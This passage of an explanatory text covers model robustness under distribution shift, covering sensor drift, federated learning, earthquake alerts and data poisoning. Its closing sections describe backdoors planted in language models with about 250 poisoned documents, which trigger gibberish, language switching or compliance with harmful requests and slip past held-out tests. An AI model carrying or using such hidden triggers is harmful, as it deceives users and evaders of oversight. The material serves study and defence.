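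The last step is necessary because the names can't be inferred from the data. If everyone swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 after training, the images would look the same, so the estimate wouldn't reflect the change.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. They built each image from three random images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the three parts were independent. They then distorted the images by changing each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the centre. The method accurately estimated the loss of a model trained on undistorted images, even under strong distortion. When they used the estimates to retrain the model, it did worse than the original under slight distortion but far better under strong distortion.

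Real data rarely split into three parts that are independent given the label. An email's wording, sender and time of day may all depend on which spam campaign sent it. Predictions based on the three parts then make the same mistakes, and their agreement overstates their accuracy, as it did for the annotators who copied each other. Steinhardt and Liang can allow for hidden subtypes such as campaigns if the parts are independent within each subtype and the scores contain enough information to distinguish the subtypes. They call the three-part assumption the most restrictive part of their method.

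### Sources that never took part

With many sources, a model can meet new data from a source it knows or data from a source that never contributed. The network that memorized the weather stations' offsets, for example, did much better on new readings from those stations than at new stations. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, separate the two effects:

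- out-of-sample gap = loss on new data from known sources − loss on training data
- participation gap = loss on data from new sources − loss on new data from known sources

To measure both gaps, they hold out some sources entirely, for example 20%, and some of the data from each remaining source. Earlier work usually did only one of these, so it couldn't separate the gaps. Their federated models had the following accuracies.

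| Task | Training data | New data, known sources | New sources | Participation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST-10) | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters (EMNIST-62) | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Next character, Shakespeare | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
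| Next word, Stack Overflow | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 |

Most of these gaps are small, though the 0.7-point gap on digits is a rise in the error rate from 0.4% to 1.1%. In most tasks the out-of-sample gap is much larger. When Yuan and colleagues trained on all the data in one place, the gaps were similar, at 0.4 to 4.3 points, so they come mainly from differences between sources rather than from federated training.

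The two largest gaps deserve some caution. They come from photographs, which have no natural sources, so Yuan and colleagues created artificial ones by grouping similar pictures. When they instead used a common method that only varies how often each label occurs in a source, the participation gap almost disappeared. Such simulations can therefore make a model look much more reliable for new users than it is. Accuracy was also unusually low more often on new sources, which an average can hide.

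The number of sources mattered as well as the number of data points. One experiment on digits kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the number of sources, from 5% of them with 128 examples each to 80% with 8 examples each. Accuracy was higher with more sources, both for those that took part and for those that didn't.

Yuan and colleagues assume that participating and new sources come from the same population, so the training data come to resemble that population as more sources join. But if people with old phones never take part, recruiting more people with new phones won't close the gap for those with old ones. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) also separates the two gaps and derives an error bound for each.

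### Training for the worst mixture

If nobody knows which sources will matter in use, one option is to prepare for all mixtures of them. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) assumes that the distribution in use is a mixture of the sources' distributions with unknown shares πᵢ. Training then looks for the rule h that solves

min over h of [max over π of Σ πᵢRᵢ(h)],

where Rᵢ(h) is the expected loss on source i and the shares sum to 1. If every mixture is possible, the worst one always puts all its weight on the source with the highest loss. The method therefore minimizes the loss of the worst-off source. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) treats this as one case of a wider family of problems in which one set of variables minimizes a quantity and another maximizes it.

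This protection can increase everyone else's error. Suppose again that 70% of diners like spice, and that x has standard deviation 1. The pooled slope of 0.4 gives the majority a squared error of 0.36 and the minority 1.96. Training for the worst mixture gives a slope of 0, which lowers the minority's error to 1 but raises the majority's to 1, almost triple what it was. The predictions then no longer depend on x. A narrower range of mixtures makes the compromise less extreme. If the minority's share in use can be anywhere between 20% and 40%, the best slope is 0.2.

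A faulty source is a much bigger problem. If one weather station is stuck at 120 °C and the others are near 20 °C, the estimate with the lowest worst-case error is close to 70 °C, much further off than even the plain average. Robust statistics limits the influence of an extreme source, whereas worst-mixture training lets it determine the answer. Anyone who combines the two first has to decide which extreme sources are accurate.

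Small sources are also a problem for worst-mixture training. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the guarantee depends on the number of examples from the smallest source, and that a typical device has only a few hundred. The paper therefore pools devices into larger groups and protects the worst-off group. This makes the losses easier to estimate, but a person whose data differ from the rest of their group's loses the protection.

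Group distributionally robust optimization divides the training data into groups that the developer defines in advance, and minimizes the loss on the group where that loss is highest. It requires knowing the group of each training example, and it can be ineffective for very large networks. If a network fits every training example perfectly, its training loss is zero in every group. The developer then has to stop training early or penalize large weights for the method to make a difference.

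### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

None of these results rules out very bad outcomes, so it matters how models behave under shifts that occur in practice. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, was an important step because it tests models on real data from new sources, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras and tissue slides from a new hospital.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used several of these datasets to compare many models' accuracy on the distribution they were trained on with their accuracy on a shifted one. For wildlife photographs, satellite images and variants of two standard image collections, models that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the shifted one. The relation held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training, and it was more precise than existing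 theory would suggest.

In theory, models that perform almost equally well on one distribution can perform very differently on another. The quadratic and fourth-degree fits would look the same on a noisy test between 0 and 1, because their squared errors are 0.000003 and 0.000005 and the noise adds 0.01 to each. Between 1 and 2, one error is about 600 times the other. Miller and colleagues' results are good evidence that common image models do not usually diverge like this under the shifts they studied.

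However, the relation was weaker for tissue slides and for some artificial distortions of photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest, based on a simple model with normally distributed data, that the relation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the inputs. A developer can't easily tell in advance which kind of shift a new hospital will bring, and checking requires labels from that hospital.

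Even a perfect correlation would not make the accuracies equal. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on matched test data, and 50%, 57% and 64% on data from new users. The matched scores identify the best model, but its score overestimates its accuracy for new users by 26 points. Accuracy on matched data is therefore a sensible way to choose between models if no other labels are available, but a poor estimate of how the chosen model will perform for new users. These findings are also five years old and concern image models, so they are weaker evidence about language models.

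### More data or more conditions

When larger models and datasets raise accuracy on test data that match the training data, accuracy on data that differ may rise too. This may not mean that scale solves the problem, because larger datasets may simply include more of the test conditions. A photo collection a thousand times larger probably has many more pictures taken at night, so a test on night pictures no longer differs much from the training data.

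In the polynomial example, the fourth-degree fit to 10,000 points between 0 and 1 has a squared error of 0.15 on inputs between 1 and 2. Spreading the 10,000 points evenly between 0 and 2 reduces that error to 0.000005. Reaching the same accuracy with points between 0 and 1 alone would take about 300 million of them. The straight line's error would stay at 1.34 no matter how many points from that range it was fitted to. In the digits experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which used real data, more sources also helped, even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

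Whether a model generalizes well or has seen thousands of similar pictures makes no difference to someone classifying night pictures, but it matters a great deal for conditions that no dataset yet contains, such as a new sensor or a new kind of fraud. A developer can test whether a model generalizes by removing one condition from a large training set, retraining, and measuring accuracy on that condition, although this is expensive for the largest models. Scale also doesn't help if the input lacks the necessary information, such as which group a diner belongs to.

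## From the 2000s: networks of cheap sensors and phones

The shifts in the previous section came mostly from new users, places or conditions, but in a network of cheap sensors, the instruments change too. *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga, 2010) traces outliers in such networks to errors, real events and malicious attacks.

### Common faults

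A simple model of a weather station is

reading = a · true temperature + b + noise,

where a good station has a = 1 and b = 0. Most faults change one part of this equation, and each breaks a different assumption first.

| Fault | Example at a weather station | Assumption violated first |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | One reading of 120 °C among readings near 20 °C | Few outliers, light tails |
| Stuck value | 20 °C at noon, at midnight and all winter | Known model class, because readings no longer depend on the temperature |
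| Offset | Every reading 2 °C too high | Known model class, because the errors at one station are not independent |
| Slow drift | An offset that grows by 0.1 °C a month | Test data match training data |

Spikes are the easiest fault to handle because they barely change a median. A station stuck at 20 °C is harder to catch because its readings look normal on a mild afternoon and become outliers only at night. Slow drift is harder still. A drift of 0.1 °C a month is about 0.003 °C a day, which is too small to see in readings with a noise of 1 °C. If all 100 stations drift alike, the city's average is off by one standard error after one month and by 36 after three years.

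### Gas sensors over three years

The best-known measurements of drift come from gas sensors. A metal-oxide sensor changes its electrical resistance when a gas reaches its surface, but this response drifts as the surface ages and collects residue from earlier gases. In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), Vergara, Vembu and colleagues exposed the same 16 sensors to six gases over 36 months under tightly controlled conditions. They collected 13,910 recordings and summarized each with 128 numbers, from which a classifier has to identify the gas.

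In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025), Schaller, Kruse and colleagues tested classifiers on these recordings in two ways. First they shuffled the recordings from all 36 months and held out a tenth at a time for testing. Then they trained on the 3,633 recordings from the first 16 months and tested on the 10,277 later ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed gases and false identifications into one number, with 1 for a perfect classifier.

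| Method | Shuffled test | Test on later months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble that Vergara and colleagues designed for drift | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Automated ensemble by Schaller and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Shuffling puts recordings from every month into both the training and the test data. We can therefore infer very little from the score of 0.98 about performance on next month's recordings, just as we could infer little about new weather stations from a random test on known ones. Even the best method in the table, which searches automatically over many models and settings, loses almost a quarter of its score.

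Ageing sensors may not explain the whole loss. *Anchor PCA* (2026) shows that the mix of gases also varies strongly between the dataset's ten batches, and that some gases are absent from several early ones. A classifier trained on little toluene data will identify toluene poorly even with a perfect sensor. In *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, Liu and Tang (2013) left toluene out because almost a year of its data is missing. They trained one classifier per batch and used past batches to predict how much weight each should get in future. Their method lost accuracy more slowly than the others they tried, but every method still got worse with time, so drift probably explains a good part of the loss.

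In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) trained several common methods on half the data from the first 10 months. On the other half, predictions made with 90% confidence were correct about 90% of the time. Over the next 26 months, accuracy fell for every method and confidence became a much poorer guide to it. Random forests did best here because their confidence fell along with their accuracy, and a developer could use that fall in confidence as a signal to retrain.

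Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a different dataset, recorded over 16 months from 72 sensors exposed to ten gases in a wind tunnel. Gas entered the tunnel 20 seconds into each recording, yet a simple classifier that used only the first tenth of a second named the right gas 94.3% of the time. The experimenters had measured each gas in separate blocks, often weeks apart, so the sensors' baseline, which drifted over time, was enough to identify the gas. When Dennler and colleagues kept only three gases measured close together in time and subtracted the baseline, accuracy after the gas arrived was slightly above 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. At least 17 publications had used the full dataset to compare classification methods.

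The experimenters could have avoided this by alternating the gases at random. Nobody can do that with sensors in other people's homes, so drift has to be corrected afterwards, usually without labels. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, still call drift a critical challenge. They propose a classifier that updates itself after every reading, using its own predictions as labels, and report that it was more accurate than existing methods in simulations on real drift data.

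Such self-labelling works only while the drift between updates is small. Suppose a sensor reads 10 for ammonia and 20 for ethanol, the classifier divides them at 15, and both readings rise by 1 a month. After a month they are 11 and 21. The classifier labels both correctly, moves its boundary to 16, and can repeat this for years. If someone instead switches the sensor off for six months, the readings come back as 16 and 26. Both are above 15, so the classifier labels both gases ethanol, and it has no true labels to correct the error.

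A sensor's readings alone can't separate drift from a real trend. If a roadside sensor reads 1% higher every month, the sensor may be ageing or the air may be getting worse, and a correction that assumes ageing would remove any real rise in pollution from the record. Telling the two apart requires a trusted sample, such as a few hours of readings taken next to an official instrument.

### Comparing stations with their neighbours

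Coney (2022), in *How useful are crowdsourced air temperature observations*, notes that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, recalibrates its thermometers every eight years. Owners of home stations made by Netatmo, a popular brand, have no central way to report whether they maintain theirs. The usual substitute is to compare each station with the ones around it.

1. Remove stations whose reported position can't be right. Meteora's *Citizen weather stations quality checks*, which documents a current software package, notes that many Netatmo stations report the same position, probably because an incomplete set-up placed them by their internet address.
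2. Collect the readings of nearby stations for the same hour and adjust them for altitude, since air usually cools by about 0.65 °C per 100 metres of height.
3. Find the median of these readings and each reading's distance from it. The median distance times 1.48 estimates the standard deviation of the good readings.
4. Flag every reading more than three of these standard deviations from the median.
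5. Over a month, remove stations with many flags, and stations whose readings don't rise and fall with their neighbours' median. The second rule catches stuck values.

Suppose nine stations report 19.2, 19.6, 19.8, 20.0, 20.1, 20.3, 20.5, 20.9 and 27.0 °C. The median is 20.1 °C and the median distance from it is 0.4 °C, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.59 °C. Readings between about 18.3 and 21.9 °C pass, and the 27.0 °C reading is almost 12 standard deviations from the median. Because the check uses medians, a few wild readings cannot widen the passing range enough to hide one another.

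A station that starts at the median and drifts by 0.1 °C a month would pass for about a year and a half. More seriously, the check works only if neighbouring stations should agree, and sometimes they shouldn't. The ninth station may stand in a paved courtyard that really is 7 °C warmer than the gardens around it. Deleting it lowers the average by almost 0.8 °C and removes the reading from the one place where somebody might need a heat warning. Coney writes that there is no way to tell whether an odd Netatmo reading comes from a real local effect, a badly placed station or a faulty instrument. Cleaning the data this way can therefore remove the small hot and cold spots that are a main reason for having a dense network.

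The check also misses any error that neighbouring stations share. Suppose the ninth station now reads 20.2 °C, and then the sun comes out. Eight stations hang on sunny walls and read 2.5 °C too high, while the one in the shade still correctly reads 20.1 °C. The median rises to 22.5 °C, and the shaded station is now four standard deviations below it, so the check deletes the only accurate reading and keeps the eight wrong ones. A faulty software update to every station of one brand would have the same effect, as would drift at the same rate everywhere.

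Comparing cheap sensors with official instruments can correct errors the sensors share. At four low-cost stations next to official ones in Belgium, readings were 0.15 °C too warm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 °C, and the error depended strongly on sunshine. A statistical correction removed the average error and halved the standard deviation to 0.28 °C. But those four stations were carefully placed, and a correction learned from them doesn't account for errors caused by bad placement, such as putting a station above a barbecue.

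### Phones as earthquake detectors

Android Earthquake Alerts, a warning system run by Google, looks for an unusual signal that many phones share at once, whereas a weather network treats a reading as suspect if neighbouring sensors don't share it. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how a phone lying still uses its motion sensor, the one that turns the screen, to detect the fast first waves of an earthquake. The phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which compares signals from many phones to determine whether an earthquake is happening and estimate its position and magnitude. Warnings then travel faster than the slower, more destructive waves.

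Most phone shaking is not caused by earthquakes. Suppose an area has 100 phones and each has a 1% chance of being jolted in any ten seconds. If the jolts are independent, the chance that ten or more phones are jolted in the same ten seconds is about 1 in 13 million. The calculation fails if one cause jolts many phones, just as it failed for annotators who copied from each other. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. According to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*, only three of the alerts were false, two caused by thunderstorms and one by a mass notification that made many phones vibrate.

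On 14 February 2025, probably after the three years had ended, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that Brazil's seismographs recorded nothing. Google switched the system off in Brazil and apologized, but according to 9to5Google it did not yet know the cause. Even so, false alerts seem rare for a system that had issued warnings for over 2,000 earthquakes by July 2025.

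Its worst failure was a missed warning. On 6 February 2023 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck south-east Türkiye, and the system estimated it at 4.5 to 4.9. The energy an earthquake releases grows by a factor of 10^1.5, about 32, with each unit of magnitude, so the estimate was too low by a factor of at least

10^(1.5 · (7.8 − 4.9)) ≈ 22,000.

The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system sent only 469 top-level alerts, which sound a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. Ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds' warning. Half a million got a quieter notice meant for light shaking, which was unlikely to wake anyone when the earthquake struck at 04:17. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake that day and sent 8,158 top-level alerts.

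Stogaitis gives the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate as 0.25, down from 0.50 three years earlier. But a median doesn't measure the rare large errors, which matter most here. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, while their energy grows 32-fold, so each unit contributes about three times as much total energy as the one below it. The distribution of energy therefore has an extremely heavy tail. Developers see thousands of small earthquakes but hardly any of the giant ones that the system has to work on.

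Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithm, changed it and simulated the first Turkish earthquake again. The new version produced 10 million top-level alerts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they changed the algorithm after seeing this earthquake. A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 was a better test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and 99% precision, meaning that almost all alerts were correct. But the Istanbul earthquake released about 250 times less energy than the one in 2023, and the evaluation is largely Google's own.

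The latest evidence comes from Venezuela, where two powerful earthquakes struck in June 2026. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a scientist who works on the system, points to videos in which the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the alert. The videos show that the system can work in a large disaster, but not how often it does, because people whose phones stayed silent had no alert to film. Google's user survey, in which 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents found the alerts very helpful, too reaches only people who received one.

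### Tampering with a thermometer

People also have reasons to falsify a sensor's readings. In April 2026 users of the betting website Polymarket were wagering on the day's temperature in Paris, which the site reportedly took from a single official thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reports that on 6 April the thermometer's reading jumped by 4 °C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different temperatures, and one user made almost €30,000. A similar spike followed on 15 April according to DL News, or on 19 April according to Euronews. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and its data, then filed a complaint for tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). No court had ruled on the suspected tampering.

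This was a professional instrument, better maintained than any garden station, but that evidently wasn't enough once bets depended on a single reading. Comparing neighbouring stations works well against a jump like this one. If the bets had depended on the median of nine stations, someone would have had to tamper with five of them to move it arbitrarily far.

A more careful manipulator would keep the false readings within the check's limits. Suppose someone controls the four coldest of the nine stations in the earlier example, before the sun came out, and adds 1 °C to each reading. The average and the median both rise by about 0.4 °C, but the check flags nothing, and the stations agree more closely than before.

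## From 2012: deliberate poisoning of training data

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Unlike a faulty sensor, a poisoner can study the checks for bad data and adapt to them. Poisoners choose points that do as much harm as possible while still looking normal, and they can select many points for their combined effect.

With enough examples, random label errors largely average out, as they did for the handwritten digits. Someone poisoning a company's spam filter data would instead concentrate the wrong labels on one kind of message.

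### The limit on learning from malicious data

Suppose 3 of every 100 clean messages are copies of the same newsletter, correctly labelled "not spam". For every 100 clean messages, a poisoner adds three more copies labelled "spam", so half the copies now have each label. The data would look exactly the same if the newsletter really were spam and the poisoner had added the "not spam" copies. No method can be right in both cases, so the poisoner can cause errors on 3% of clean mail, however many messages the company collects.

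Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in the late 1980s that almost every class of yes-or-no rules has this weakness. If a fraction ε of the training data is malicious, no method can guarantee an error rate below

ε/(1 − ε).

In the example ε is 3/103, which gives 3%.

In principle, a learner can keep the damage this small by choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on all the training data. Suppose there are n clean points and m poisoned ones, and the best rule for clean data has an error rate of R*. That rule makes about R*n mistakes on the clean points and at most m on the poisoned ones. The chosen rule makes no more mistakes than that in total, so its error rate on clean data is at most about

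R* + m/n.

Three poisoned points per 100 clean ones therefore add at most three percentage points to the error, provided there is enough data for the error on the training points to match the error on new ones. But finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, even for linear rules. Practical methods instead use a loss that is easier to minimize, which can give poisoned points much more influence.

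### Poisoning support vector machines

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score s(x), it minimizes the average of

max(0, 1 − y·s(x)),

plus a penalty on large weights. The loss keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so one extreme point can outweigh several ordinary ones.

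In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that a single malicious training point can sharply increase a classifier's error rate. They write that earlier studies had poisoned only simple anomaly detectors. They trained classifiers on 100 handwritten digits to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In their example runs, adding one carefully chosen image to the training set raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

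A randomly mislabelled digit did much less damage. In the first task, the image started as a 7 labelled "1". The changes that did the most harm also straightened its lower stroke, so it looked more like a 1. A check that compares images with their labels would have been less likely to flag the finished image than the original 7.

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning method and the training data, though they called knowing the training data generally unrealistic. Their results also varied a lot between runs because the training sets were so small. One image is 1% of a 100-image training set, but a poisoner would need 10,000 images to make up 1% of a set of a million.

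### Data cleaning and how it fails

The obvious defence is to delete suspicious points before training. A developer can easily test whether a cleaning rule stops known attacks, but it is much harder to show that nobody will find a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, addressed this by calculating a limit on the harm any attack can do.

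Their developer deletes every point that lies too far from the centre of its class, then trains on the rest. A poisoned point can affect the model only if it lies in the allowed region, so its loss can't exceed the highest loss at any allowed point. With m poisoned points and n clean ones, the worst loss that a poisoner can cause is at most about

min over θ of [clean loss of θ + (m/n) · highest loss of θ at an allowed point],

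where θ stands for the model's parameters. Suppose some model has a clean loss of 0.05, its loss is at most 2 at every allowed point, and there are three poisoned points per 100 clean ones. The limit is then 0.05 + 0.03 · 2 = 0.11. If a looser cleaning rule allows a loss of 10, this model only guarantees 0.35.

The calculation assumes that the clean training data represent new data well and that cleaning removes few important clean points. It also produces a candidate attack. If the attack does almost as much harm as the limit allows, the limit is not too pessimistic.

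Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the developer knows the true centre of each class. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on images of dogs and fish, none of the attacks they considered raised the error rate above 4%, even with 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. The certified limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, three poisoned points per 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the very large number of features in the reviews, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker more ways to avoid the check.

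In practice the developer has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets. With 30%, the poison moved the centres so far that the error on 1s and 7s rose to 40%. This is deliberate masking. A trusted sample would help, because the poisoner can't move centres estimated from it.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks against five common cleaning rules. These rules delete points that

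- lie far from the centre of their class,
- lie far from that centre along the line between the two classes,
- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- lie far from their nearest neighbours.

Older attacks, which were not designed to get past data cleaning, failed against these rules. The new attacks got past the rules and did more damage than the 2017 attack.

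| Study | Data | Poisoned points per 100 clean | Cleaning | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Pairs of handwritten digits | 1 | None | 2–5% | 15–20% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | IMDB film reviews | 3 | Distance from the true class centres | 12% | 23% |
| Koh and colleagues | IMDB film reviews | 3 | Five common rules | 12% | 29% |
| Koh and colleagues | Enron emails, spam or not | 3 | Five common rules | 3% | 24% |

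The rules failed because they check each point separately, while the poisoned points affect one another's results. Several poisoned points close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so none looks isolated. A model trained on them may also fit them well, so that their loss is low. Even a stronger penalty on large weights, which limits the influence of any single point, could make matters worse because it made it harder for the model to fit the few poisoned points alongside the clean ones.

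The classifier's error on the Enron emails rose by 21 percentage points. With enough data, choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes would raise the error by at most three points. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from how the classifier was trained, and the clean data may still contain enough information to do better. Researchers have since developed robust estimators for data with many features, which search for groups of points that together shift the result.

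Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker had the clean training data, the test data and the details of the training method. In practice, an attacker can often download the same public data and cleaning tools as the developer. The study covered linear classifiers and automatic checks. A person might still notice that a poisoned email is nonsense, but nobody can read every document in a web crawl.

### Backdoors in language models

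If poisoning raises a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, testing it on any decent trusted sample will reveal the problem. An attacker can avoid detection with a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a language model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly long documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested. The team came from the UK AI Security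 Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half the runs used about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest used only the two smallest model sizes, with about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each one. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

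The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the perplexity of the generated text, which is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it. An increase of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training for every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

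The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours in smaller experiments.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Training | Main result |
|---|---|---|
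| Gibberish | From scratch, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents worked at every size and 100 did not |
| Switching from English to German | Continued pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters | Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% |
| Switching from English to German | Fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave over 80% success in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 |
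| Obeying harmful requests | Fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and of GPT-3.5 Turbo | The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data |

Without the trigger, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard tests. The attack's success depended on the training settings as well as the number of poisoned examples. In one set of fine-tuning runs, a lower learning rate raised the number needed from 20 to 90. When many poisoned examples arrived in the same training batch, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it learned from them in fewer steps.

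It is much less clear whether these backdoors would survive in a finished product. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but the main experiment stopped before this stage. In small tests of such further training, 50 to 100 examples of correct behaviour greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost removed it from Pythia. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on larger models as inconclusive.

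They also did not test complex behaviours, such as an AI agent that takes harmful actions only in certain situations, or models above 13 billion parameters. Many current models are far larger and train on trillions of tokens. Within the range tested, the results are strong evidence that simple backdoors planted during pretraining need a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but they do not prove that 250 web pages can take over any commercial chatbot.

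### Why so few documents can be enough

The result seems to conflict with the theory, in which the corrupted fraction limits the harm. The attack succeeds nearly every time someone uses the trigger, even when only about one document in a million is malicious.

The theoretical limits concern average error over ordinary inputs, while the backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. Let f be the share of clean documents that contain the trigger. With m poisoned documents and n clean ones, the poisoned share of the documents with the trigger is

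m/(m + fn).

Suppose the largest training set consists of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 more are poisoned.

| How often the trigger occurs in clean documents | Clean documents with the trigger | Poisoned share of documents with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 50 million | about 5 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 260 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 million | 0.01% |

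If the trigger is rare enough, nearly everything the model learns about it comes from the poisoner. As in the newsletter example, where the disputed messages made up 3% of all mail, the poisoned data outweighs the clean data on a small set of inputs. The average error on clean inputs therefore rises by no more than the fraction of clean inputs in that set. For a trigger that occurs in one document in 50 million, that increase is far too small to measure.

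Adding clean data therefore hardly helps, because almost none of it contains the trigger. But this doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, or why training on billions of clean tokens didn't make the larger models forget the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data.

The low average error offers little protection, because attackers can choose when the trigger appears, by typing it themselves or placing it on a page that the model will read. This breaks the assumption that test data match training data, since inputs that rarely occur naturally become common in use. A held-out test offers no protection either. If the trigger occurs in one clean document in 50 million, a random test set of 10,000 documents has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing it.

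### How average performance falls as the poisoned share grows

The corrupted fraction, ε, matters much more when poison lowers a model's quality on ordinary text. In simple cases, the harm grows with the square of ε. If one weather station in 100 reads 10 °C too high, the average rises by 0.1 °C, which adds 0.01 to its expected squared error. If two stations do, the average rises by 0.2 °C, which adds 0.04, four times as much.

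In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (September 2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove that the same generally holds when the loss is smooth enough and has a well-defined minimum. The loss is almost flat near the minimum, so a shift of order ε in the parameters raises the loss by only order ε².

Their experiments with language models did not follow this pattern. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison, which was either gibberish or text that switched into French. They compared each model with one of the same size that had trained for equally long on clean text. On clean test text, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

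Cε^a,

where the exponent a was generally not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training and were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training, so a value measured on one model can't simply be used to predict the harm to another.

Halder and colleagues propose heavy tails as the explanation. Suppose the chance that a clean value exceeds t is t^(−q), and the learner cuts every value off at some level τ. The choice of τ involves the same trade-off as in gradient clipping, and the best compromise depends on how many examples there are per parameter. When there are few, the harm is approximately

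K₁/τ^q + K₂ετ²,

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. The best cutoff makes this proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With ample data for every parameter, the harm is

(K₃/τ^(q−1) + K₄ετ)²,

which is proportional to ε^(2−2/q) at the best cutoff.

If a developer removes 99% of the poison, the harm falls by the following factors, depending on the exponent.

| Clean data | Few examples per parameter | Ample examples per parameter |
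|---|---|---|
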